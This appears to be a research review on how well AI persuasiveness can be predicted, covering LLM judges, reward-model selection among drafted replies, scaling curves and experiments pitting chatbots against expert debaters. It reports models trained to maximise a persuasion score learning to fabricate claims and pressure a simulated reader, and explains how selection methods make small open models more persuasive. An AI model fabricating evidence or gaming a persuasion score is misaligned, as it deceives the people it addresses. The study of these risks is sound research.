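A second check comes closer to prediction. Han and colleagues replaced the poster's last message with one that a language model wrote in the poster's place, then gave the new version to the judge. The 96% fell to 66.9%, or to 60.5% when the model had no description of the poster's personality and habits. Even this is easier than judging a draft, because the model could still read the poster's earlier messages in the discussion.

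The judge also scored the general quality of the persuader's arguments, and that score identified the successful discussion 76.6% of the time. It was instructed not to base this score mainly on whether the poster changed their mind, but the text included the poster's reaction, which a fair test of forecasting would hide.

Han and colleagues also ran into excessive agreement, because language models are so easy to influence. To counter it, the researchers added a line to each simulated poster's personality saying that it holds its position firmly and doesn't easily accept other views. Such a line can make the average success rate more realistic, but it can't teach the model which arguments a stubborn person would find hardest to resist.

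### Agreeing with people about which argument is better

Models look like more capable judges when they are scored against people's opinions of the arguments. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used 833 political debates from a website where readers voted on which side argued more convincingly. GPT-4 matched the majority's choice of "for", "against" or "tie" in 60.5% of debates, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. It did about as well as an individual voter, who agreed with the other voters 60.7% of the time. GPT-3.5 matched the majority in 42.7% of debates and Llama 2 in 24.9%.

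In the same study, models also predicted which side a particular voter would agree with after reading the debate, given facts such as the voter's age, religion and party. GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time and paid human judges 39.9%. GPT-4 was almost as accurate about voters' opinions *before* the debate, at 42.8%, so it may mostly have been guessing what voters already thought rather than predicting persuasion.

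In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a more recent study, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) showed 288 people pairs of AI-written arguments for banning single-use plastics and asked them to choose one from each pair. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority's choice 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time.

The gap between these figures exaggerates the judge's advantage, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with another individual. If every pair of arguments had divided people in the same proportion, an agreement rate of 56% would mean that about 67% of people preferred the more popular argument (0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56). A typical person would then match the majority 67% of the time, five points less than the judge's 72%. With 50 pairs of arguments on a single topic, the margin of error on the judge's figure is about 12 points either way. Bamberger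 and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison. They left out one participant at a time and checked whether the judge or that participant agreed better with the rest. The judge did at least as well as the participant 84% of the time.

So GPT-5-mini is probably as good as an ordinary person at predicting which of these arguments people prefer. That doesn't make it good at predicting persuasion, because the message people expected to be more persuasive, or rated as more persuasive, was more effective in only 58% of the comparisons O'Keefe reviewed. If a judge matches people's preference 72% of the time, and that preference is right 58% of the time, the judge picks the more effective message in about 54% of pairs (0.72 × 0.58 + 0.28 × 0.42), assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. This is close to the models' results on Change My View, though the figures come from very different kinds of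 message.

### Do models favour their own writing?

A developer might use one model both to write messages and to choose the best one. Many studies have found that language models rate their own answers higher than other judges do, a tendency known as self-preference. But *UDA* (2025), a study of how to correct such biases, found that some models underrate themselves. On one benchmark, models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

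A model may also favour its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on questions with known correct answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was justified. Models still preferred their own wrong answers at times, mainly on tasks they were bad at. They did so less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

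Even harmful self-preference may have little to do with who wrote the answer. A model that can't solve a problem will often misjudge other models' solutions too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how each judge voted on its own answers with how it voted on another model's. In that comparison, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

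Persuasive messages are harder to study this way because there is no correct answer to check a rating against. If Claude rates its own argument above a human one, only an experiment on readers can show whether Claude is right or biased toward its own writing. Anthropic suspected its models of this bias but did not separate it from the other possible causes. Studies of open-ended writing don't resolve the question either. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that earlier research had done little to reduce self-preference, and tried to reduce it by changing the style of the responses and the data used in the models' later training.

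Self-preference matters more when a model compares its messages with another model's than when it compares its own drafts. Suppose a model has written two messages with true effects of 6 and 4 percentage points, and another model has written one with an effect of 5. If the first model judges all three perfectly except for adding 2 points to its own, its scores are 8, 6 and 5. It still picks the better of its own drafts, but it wrongly ranks its weaker draft above the other model's message. Anyone using its scores to compare the two models would overestimate its advantage.

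### Can a model forecast the effect of its own message?

No published study appears to have had a model forecast how far its own message would move people and then measured the effect in an experiment. Self-preference studies test whether a model prefers its own work, and the Change My View studies have models judge messages that people wrote.

A model might judge its own argument better than another reader could, because it might have access to its reasons for choosing an example or a tone, which the other reader would have to guess. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested a related idea by asking models to predict their own behaviour. When models were given the exact questions they would later face, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. When they were given just an abstract description of the test, the correlation was 0.04.

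More information improved the predictions, but the models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Given a record of their own past behaviour, they reached a correlation of 0.19, while a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same record. The models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's.

Predicting a message's effect should be harder for a model than predicting its own answers, because the effect also depends on the readers. A model that can't predict its own answers better than an outsider can is unlikely to have an advantage in predicting how strangers will react to them. This is only an argument by analogy, however, and models may be better at assessing finished texts than at predicting their own behavior.

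An experiment could settle the question by repeating the test in which people picked the best of five messages by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, but with a model picking from batches of its own messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1 percentage point, it would need about 6,300 readers for the picked messages and as many for randomly drawn ones, assuming opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's earlier views. A third group could read messages that a different model had picked from the same batches. Without that group, a gain would show that a model can recognise persuasive messages, but not that it judges its own messages better than another model would.

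## Does learning from measured persuasion make prediction better?

The models that judged replies on Change My View relied on general knowledge and did only a little better than chance. Someone who has already measured the effects of many messages can train a model on those messages and their effects. They adjust the model until its scores match the measured effects as closely as possible, then test it on messages left out of the training.

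Training can correct mistakes that prompting doesn't. For example, a prompted model will keep favouring replies that reuse the poster's own words, no matter how many drafts it reads, but a model trained on the posters' reactions would learn to give higher scores to replies with words the poster didn't use. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) combines prompting and training. A language model rates Change My View arguments on qualities such as interest and shareability, and a simpler statistical model learns which ratings are associated with successful arguments.

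### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The strongest evidence that training helps comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which is a model that predicts a score. They took 56,283 persuasive conversations from their first study and cut each one off after every turn, so a seven-turn conversation gave seven examples. They trained the model to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which helped to stop it from memorising quirks of the training data.

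In the second study, the persuading model drafted 12 replies to each message a participant wrote. The reward model scored all 12, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Other participants, chosen at random, talked with the same persuading model without this selection. The third study used 20 drafts instead of 12.

| Persuading model | Study | Effect without selection (pp) | Effect with selection (pp) | Gain (pp) |
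|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 1.0 |

Selection made the two Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The proprietary models in the third study gained 0.8 points on average. A smaller test of proprietary models in the second study found no gain, with a margin of error of about one point.

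Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations. This added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. One likely reason is that a conversation often looks successful because the participant was easy to persuade, so much of what the model imitates may not be what made the conversation successful. But imitation did work in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), where a model trained on persuasive data changed attitudes 73% more than the model it started from.

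Selection also reduced the share of the Llama models' claims that an AI fact-checker rated as accurate, by 2.2 percentage points. The proprietary models' accuracy fell by less, and those falls could be due to chance. The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A reward model that also penalised inaccuracy might therefore lose little of the gain in persuasion.

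### How much of the effect is predictable?

If the reward model's scores were unrelated to persuasion, the top-scoring reply would be no more persuasive on average than any other. The gain from selecting it therefore shows that some of the difference between replies is predictable. How much is predictable depends on how widely the replies' effects vary, as it did when people picked the best of five messages.

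With 12 replies, the formula used there gives an expected gain per turn of 1.63 × *r* × *s*, where *r* is the correlation between the scores and the replies' true effects, and *s* is the standard deviation of those effects. Suppose that a conversation contains seven replies and their effects add up. Then

2.3 = 7 × 1.63 × *r* × *s*,

so *r* × *s* is about 0.2 points. If the seven effects also vary independently, the standard deviation for whole conversations is √7 × *s*. The table shows what the gain implies for three possible values.

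| Standard deviation of conversations' effects (pp) | Standard deviation of replies' effects (pp) | Correlation of scores with replies' effects | Pairs of replies in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 59% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 56% |

Nobody has measured which row is right, but the middle one seems a reasonable guess. Campaign adverts' effects have a standard deviation of about half their average, which would suggest 3 or 4 points here, but replies by one model, with one set of instructions, to one person probably differ less. If the middle row is right, the reward model orders individual pairs of replies only moderately well. It still makes the Llama models almost a third more persuasive, because it chooses among 12 replies at every turn.

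An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed this skill. The study's standard errors imply that a participant's final rating typically differed by about 15 points from what their first rating would predict. In the middle row, the reward model's forecasts would correlate with these individual differences at only 0.27 × 2/15, or about 0.04, yet that is enough for a gain of 2.3 points. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trained predictors on conversations about giving to charity. They predicted the amount donated better than chance, but not whether people agreed to donate. Even the predictor of agreement might be of some use for choosing replies, but finding out would require testing it on real people.

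The proprietary models gained 0.8 points from 20 drafts, which by the same arithmetic implies a value of *r* × *s* less than a third as large as for the Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' training makes the proprietary models' replies more alike, which would leave the reward model with less variation to choose from. The reward model may also have been worse at telling these models' good replies from their bad ones.

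### Do more facts mean more persuasion?

A reward model's score doesn't show why a message is persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues also found a pattern that anyone can use. Conversations containing more fact-checkable claims tend to be more persuasive. Across the eight sets of instructions they gave their models, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.77, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the experimental conditions.

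As a forecasting rule, this means that the instruction that produces more claims will persuade more. The published averages cover eight instructions in each of four sets of conversations, which gives 28 pairs per set and 112 in total. The rule gets 101 pairs right, with one tie. That is an excellent score, but the pairs are far from independent because all four sets use the same instructions. The rule also fits O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, in which giving more evidence was one of only two choices with a reliable advantage.

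The rule does much worse at comparing models. The next table shows how many claims each model made in the third study when told to focus on facts and when given other instructions. The predicted gain is 0.30 points for each extra claim.

| Model | Claims, other instructions | Claims, told to use facts | Predicted gain (pp) | Actual gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
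| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 | 27.8 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 6.7 | 2.8 |

Grok-3 made the most claims under both kinds of instructions, but was the third most persuasive of the four models each time. The rule also overestimates Grok-3's gain by almost four points, even though the figure of 0.30 comes partly from these conversations. Chen and colleagues later found that the factual instruction made OpenAI's models less persuasive, which is another reason not to rely on the rule for a new model.

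Accuracy may explain part of Grok-3's result. Only 45% of its claims were accurate when it focused on facts, compared with 73% otherwise. Its number of accurate claims rose by six to seven, about the same as for the older GPT-4o, and the two models' persuasiveness also rose by similar amounts. In the third study as a whole, an extra inaccurate claim added almost nothing to persuasion. Counting only accurate claims might therefore predict persuasion better, but this rule needs to be tested on new data.

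The number of claims also explains little of the reward model's success. Selecting responses with it added 1.15 claims to the Llama models' conversations. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain, so the reward model must have selected for something besides the number of claims. Counting claims is probably a weak substitute for a trained predictor when choosing between two drafts written to the same instructions.

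Researchers can combine both kinds of prediction with knowledge of the model and its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict attitude change from these and other features of the experiment, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. Each prediction was made without using that conversation's result. The 500 conversations shifted people's attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They also contained four times as many claims as the average conversation, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

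### Likes and impressions of persuasiveness

Experiments with tens of thousands of people are expensive, so other researchers have trained predictors on data that is easier to get. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, used likes on Twitter. They collected about 1.6 million pairs of tweets from company accounts. In most pairs, the tweets had similar content and came from the same account within 45 days, but one got clearly more likes. They trained Vicuna, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on this kind of data and asked it which tweet in a pair had done better.

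| Model | Accuracy on new companies | Accuracy on later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna before training, with 5 examples | 50.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4, with 10 examples | 55.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 10 examples | 61.9% | 59.7% |
| Vicuna after training | 77.3% | 78.2% |

Training improved Vicuna's predictions from chance level to well above those of GPT-4o, a much stronger model in general. The improvement extended to companies and dates that were not in the training data, so Vicuna had learned more than which brands are popular.

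But likes are a poor measure of persuasion. People can like a tweet because they already agree with it or because it has a nice picture, and some of the pairs differ in their images as well as their words. Twitter also didn't assign readers to tweets at random, so the more popular tweet may have reached more people or a friendlier audience. The trained model is good at predicting which tweet gets more likes, but that tweet may not be the more persuasive one.

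Singh and colleagues also examined how well human marketers predict an advert's performance, using more than 1,000 adverts from a large company. They treated the money spent on each advert as a sign of how well the marketers expected it to do. The correlations between spending and measures such as clicks and cost per purchase were only 0.04 to 0.21. Singh and colleagues call these correlations insignificant, although the p-values they report are tiny. But budgets are a weak guide to what marketers expect, since a company may spend more on an advert because the product is important or the audience is large.

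A third kind of predictor learns from people's impressions of a text. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) collected 2,697 short texts, such as headlines and debate remarks, and had language models rewrite each one to sound more or less persuasive. Three people with arts or humanities degrees compared each rewrite with the original, and a small language model learned to predict their average judgement. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the judgements, compared with 0.388 for the difference in length alone. It also did well on types of text it hadn't trained on.

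Pauli and colleagues say they measure a style of writing, not whether it persuades anyone, and the two can differ. Their scorer rated Llama 3's rewrites as much more persuasive when the model was told to write as a tabloid journalist than as a science journalist. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, however, the most effective instruction called for facts and evidence. A campaign that used the scorer to choose its messages might therefore pick the tabloid version even if the other would persuade more people.

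*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* suggests that training a model on people's preferences between replies may not directly make it better at changing attitudes, because the training rewards the reply people prefer, whether or not it changes their attitudes.

### New issues, new audiences and misleading scores

Even Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, which learned from real changes in attitude, has had a fairly easy test. Its training data included conversations about the same 697 issues that the later studies used. The participants also came from the same pool of British adults on a survey website, and some took part more than once. The experiments therefore show that the model can predict the effects of new replies on the issues and audience it was trained on. To test it on new issues, researchers could train it on conversations about 600 of the 697 and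 run the selection experiment on the other 97.

A campaign most needs a forecast when an issue is new and there are no results to train on. Patterns such as the value of accurate facts may carry over, but knowing which argument works best on housing may not help with a scandal that broke last week. Singh and colleagues' results on later dates are encouraging, but company marketing probably changes less from year to year than political argument does.

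Another problem is that a model trained to get high persuasion scores may learn to make things up. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small Qwen models by rewarding them for changing the beliefs of a simulated reader. With a stubborn reader, the larger model's average belief shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. But both models increasingly used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief" and fabricated claims. In one set of tests, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

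A sentence like that might persuade a simulated reader but only annoy a real one. The rising score shows that the models got better at persuading the simulation, and only an experiment with people could show whether they became more persuasive to humans. Singh and colleagues' tests of their model's writing have a similar weakness. Their trained model beat GPT-4o at rewriting tweets, but the judge was another model trained on the same kind of data, including the test set. Two models trained on the same likes will tend to make the same mistakes.

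Choosing among 12 replies is less risky than training a model to maximize a score, because the chosen reply is one the model might have written anyway. The risk grows with the number of replies, since a larger set is more likely to contain a strange one that the predictor badly overrates.

### Who benefits from a good predictor?

A predictor built to measure how persuasive AI is can also be used to make it more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment showed. The same scores could help a developer find its model's most manipulative replies or help a propagandist choose them. Pauli and colleagues acknowledge that their own scorer could be misused this way, but argue that the benefits outweigh the harms because recognising persuasive language helps people resist it.

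That argument is weaker for a predictor of actual attitude change, because a persuader can benefit from forecasts that are too inaccurate for a safety team. A correlation of 0.27 between scores and replies' true effects would be enough to explain the Llama models' gain. But if a safety team used the same scores to flag the top tenth of replies, it would catch only about a fifth of the most persuasive tenth, assuming scores and effects follow bell curves.

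Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use this method to turn small open models into strong persuaders without the safeguards on proprietary models. Their results support only part of that warning. The small Llama wrote the replies, but a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service chose among them. OpenAI could refuse to train such a model for a customer it didn't trust. The training also required tens of thousands of conversations with measured results, which few groups can afford to collect. Both obstacles would disappear if someone published the data and an open model could score the replies equally well, but the experiments did not test whether one could.

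## Can a new model's persuasiveness be predicted before people are exposed to it?

Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on tens of thousands of conversations in which persuasion had been measured. A developer about to release a new model has no such data for that model. But the developer has an easier task, because it only needs to predict how much the model persuades people on average, not which of twelve replies will work best.

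A model's average effect can be estimated much more precisely than the effect of a single message. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 30 short messages each across 10 American political issues, then ran an experiment with 25,982 people. Each message had at most about 36 readers on average. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the sampling error for one message is about 4 points, nearly as large as a typical effect. A model's 30 messages had up to about 1,080 readers in total, which cuts the error to about 0.8 points.

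### Are bigger models more persuasive?

Many abilities of language models improve predictably with size, so a developer might hope to read a new model's persuasiveness off a curve. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They gave all the open-weight models the same extra training in following instructions, so that this training wouldn't be confused with size. The curve that fitted best was

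effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters / 37.9 billion),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the effect is in percentage points. Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points wherever it starts. Going from 10 to 20 billion parameters therefore gains as much as going from 500 billion to a trillion, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

The curve is less reliable for individual models. It predicts 3.6 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 8.4 for one with 300 billion. The researchers assumed that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the two leading commercial models of the time, had 300 billion parameters, but neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion.

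To find out why larger models did better on average, the researchers scored each message on features such as length, readability, and moral and emotional language. Only one feature, which they called task completion, predicted persuasiveness. A message scored up to 3 points for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less didn't persuade anyone, and once the researchers controlled for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores.

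Hackenburg and colleagues therefore forecast that the persuasiveness of static messages would soon reach a ceiling of about 12 points. The logarithmic curve doesn't imply a ceiling, since it keeps rising by 0.9 points with each doubling of model size. The forecast assumes that larger models are more persuasive because of task completion, an explanation the researchers only looked for after seeing the results. A larger model might also persuade in a way that none of the 24 models did. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. Its summary no longer refers to a scaling law, and the paper concludes that making models larger "may not much increase" their persuasiveness.

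The ceiling has held so far, though the evidence is thin. In the later British experiments, a static message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points and one from GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9, although GPT-4.5 probably took more than five times as much computation to train.

In the same data, models of the same size differed in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The standard deviation between issues was 2.3 points, so knowing the issue would help someone forecast a model's effect on it more than knowing which model of that size wrote the message. Individual messages varied most, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. That is more than the one or two points that seemed plausible earlier for policy messages, and would give a good judge of drafts more variation to predict. But it includes rambling messages from very small models, and fifty drafts by one capable model would probably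 differ less.

### Does size help in conversation?

Conversation demands more of a model than a short essay does, because the other person can object. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models, measuring size by the computation used to train them. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1).

That average combines two groups of models with different gains. The gain was 1.8 points among open-weight models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. It was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, among models that their own developers had post-trained. The second result matters more to a developer, because its new model will belong to that group.

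The rule did poorly at predicting Grok-3's persuasiveness. Grok-3's training took an estimated 12 times as much computation as GPT-4o's, so the rule predicts a lead of 1.7 points. Grok-3 was actually 0.4 points ahead of the August 2024 release of GPT-4o and 2.7 points behind the March 2025 release. The researchers' curve implies that even a hundred times the computation of the leading models would add only 3.2 points, about the gap between those two releases of GPT-4o.

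The developer knows what post-training a model has had, but nobody has published a rule for converting a description of that training into a persuasive effect in percentage points. The effect of giving the model personal information about the participant is easier to predict. It added 0.4 points on average across three methods, and never more than 1 point.

Hackenburg and colleagues also suggested that AI could become more persuasive than elite human persuaders because it can produce factual claims almost instantly.

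### From a draw with campaign adverts to a win

Early comparisons found chatbots no more persuasive than campaign material. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 Americans. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to one group that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition, while another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, and their effects were still about equal five weeks later. The second experiment compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The adverts did as well on a yes-or-no measure and slightly better on a five-point scale.

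A forecast for the next generation of models based on these results would have been wrong. In a 2026 study of 19,145 participants across two experiments, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points, while an advert raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A fault in the survey had replaced the minimum wage advert with a blank page, so the researchers took the advert's effect from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the participants, which gave 5.9 points. Without the adjustment it was 9.7, still below the chatbots' effect.

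The 2026 study attributes the change to the models' greater general ability, but the instructions and the length of the conversations changed too. The 2025 chatbots were told to listen, show vulnerability and acknowledge feelings, advice taken from the training of door-to-door canvassers. In the British experiments, telling a model to imitate this style of canvassing worked significantly less well than simply asking it to be persuasive. The 2026 chatbots were either simply asked to be persuasive or told to use facts. They also wrote more than twice as much, with a median of 614 words per conversation in the first experiment and 757 in the second, compared with 258 and 281 in 2025. A better model, a better prompt and a longer conversation could each account for some of the seven-point rise on tuition.

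Grok 4 was the only model tested in both of the 2026 study's experiments, in August and November 2025, so it can serve as a baseline for comparing the other models. The table shows how many percentage points each developer's model was ahead of Grok 4 on the yes-or-no measure.

| Developer | Tuition, August | Tuition, November | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
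| Anthropic | 3.6 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Google | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 0.2 | 3.8 | −1.0 | 3.8 |

All three developers' models gained on Grok 4 on both issues, which suggests that newer models are more persuasive. But each gain is within or close to its margin of error, and if Grok 4 scored unusually low by chance in November, all three developers' models would look better by comparison. The November experiment also had the chatbots argue against whatever each participant already believed, which some models may do better than others.

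In November, every model also had roughly twice the effect when it argued for the liberal position as when it argued for the conservative one (26 versus 12 points for Claude). The side a model argued depended on the person's existing views rather than random assignment, so the gap could reflect the audience, the models or the two issues. Whatever the cause, a forecast that ignores the direction of the argument could be very wrong.

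### AI against expert persuaders

The prediction that AI would outdo elite persuaders came true within about a year. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models from four companies with human persuaders in typed conversations about 10 British policies. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. The researchers told all the models to use facts, and the models moved people by about 12.9 points.

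| Human persuaders | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but did no better than the laypeople, who had been selected through a four-round tournament. In the tournament, 1,154 people held 9,475 persuasive conversations, and the researchers invited roughly the best tenth to the main experiment.

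The selected laypeople's lead of 2.5 points over random ones suggests that past results predict a persuader's future results, though selection probably explains less than half of the lead. Within the groups of human persuaders, true ability had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If random laypeople vary by that much, even perfectly selecting the best tenth would gain only 1.2 points. The selected laypeople also had higher pay, the chance of a £1,000 prize, four days' notice and about 13 practice conversations, which may have contributed to their lead.

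Feedback helped the debaters surprisingly little. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see how far each past conversation had moved the other person and what the AI would have written instead. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The coaching may still have been useful, but the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead of them.

The gap closed when the researchers made a much simpler change, limiting the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. Under the limit, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points and matched that of the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). A forecaster who knew everything about the model but didn't know about this limit would have overestimated its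 effect by almost half. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

These results also allow a rough check on the forecasts based on model size, but they neither confirm the predicted growth nor rule it out. Hackenburg and colleagues had put the leading models of 2025 at 10.6 points and predicted 12.2 for models with ten times the computation. The 2026 figure was 12.9. However, the 2025 figure averaged over several instructions, while every model in 2026 had the factual one, which had earlier produced an effect 2.3 points larger than a plain request did. That difference alone could account for the rise. The issues and control conversations also changed.

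### Does counting claims work as a forecast?

Earlier data suggested that each extra factual claim in a conversation adds 0.30 points to the persuasive effect. In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. But when limits on the AI's length and speed cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, the earlier estimate predicted a loss of 7.5 points, nearly double the actual loss.

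Hackenburg and colleagues got their close fit by using the logarithm of the number of claims, so that each doubling of claims adds the same number of points. On that scale, the AI's loss of 4.2 points is 2.6 points per doubling. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about half, from roughly 3.0 to 4.6 per conversation, which predicts a gain of 1.6 points. Their actual gain of 1.0 is compatible with that.

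But the limited AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, even though it made 12 claims to their 4.6. The rule predicts that it would lead by more than 3 points. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or had other strengths that a count of claims doesn't measure.

Counting only accurate claims makes the predictions worse, although it seemed promising in the 2025 data. The count then explains 75% of the differences between the groups instead of 89%. People also seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

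To find out why some models and instructions worked better than others, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. How much a chatbot relied on sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people's views shifted. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, was associated with the largest shifts, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when given only the plain request. This may not explain GPT-5's success, because a chatbot may suggest a petition after the other person has started to agree. Similarly, arguing with people was associated with smaller shifts, perhaps because chatbots argue with those who resist. Only an experiment that assigned these strategies at random could separate cause from effect.

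So the number of claims is a reasonable guide to persuasiveness when a setup limits how much a persuader can write, or when people are compared with AI, but not when a model gets a new instruction.

### How much does the setting explain?

A forecaster could also try to learn from all the published experiments together. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* collected 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation in the results. Model family, format (a single text or a conversation) and subject did not explain a significant amount of the variation when the researchers tested them one at a time, but together they seemed to explain 82% of the differences between studies.

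The formula may not predict the results of new studies this well, because it estimates six numbers from only 12 results and, as the researchers warn, can fit accidents of the data. One sign of this is that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than the GPT-4 family when the researchers looked at the model alone, but clearly better once they added the other two factors.

The formula can be tested on results that came out later. For a political conversation, it starts from 0.442 standard deviations in AI's favour and subtracts 0.221 for politics. For Claude it subtracts another 0.236:

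0.442 − 0.221 − 0.236 = −0.015.

It therefore predicts that Claude will tie with human persuaders, and that models in the GPT-4 family will beat them by 0.22 standard deviations. In the 2026 British experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model, and AI as a whole beat even elite debaters by about 0.18 standard deviations, assuming opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. Claude also ranked first in the American experiments.

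The formula may have failed because its only evidence about Claude in politics came from the 2025 study in which Claude used the canvassing advice. Claude's apparent weakness may have been due to those instructions rather than the model. The meta-analysis is still a useful warning that the setting can matter as much as the model, but it includes too few studies to estimate how much the setting matters.

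### How good is a guess based on other models?

For a new model from a leading developer, the simplest forecast is the average effect of other leading models in the same experiment. The table shows how far off this forecast was in four sets of results. Each set has four models, and the forecast for each model is the average effect of the other three.

| Results | Range of effects (pp) | Average error (pp) | Largest error (pp) |
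|---|---|---|---|
| British issues, third study of 2025 | 8.6 to 11.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Tuition, August 2025 | 18.8 to 22.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Minimum wage, August 2025 | 11.7 to 15.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Both American issues, November 2025 | 11.8 to 18.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

These forecasts are good for a method that uses only one fact about the new model, that a leading company made it. Some of the error is sampling error in the experiments, which no forecaster could avoid. Using the developers' ranking from August would have improved the November forecasts.

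The method works only when the setup stays the same. In August, the average effect on tuition was almost 7 points larger than on the minimum wage, a wider gap than between any two models on either issue. GPT-5's effect differed by 9 points depending on which of two instructions it received. A forecaster therefore needs to know the issue, the direction of the argument, the outcome scale, the instructions and any limit on reply length before the model's name helps much. For models from leading developers, knowing the size does little to improve the forecast, and a change in post-training can move the effect by 3 points or more without any outward sign.

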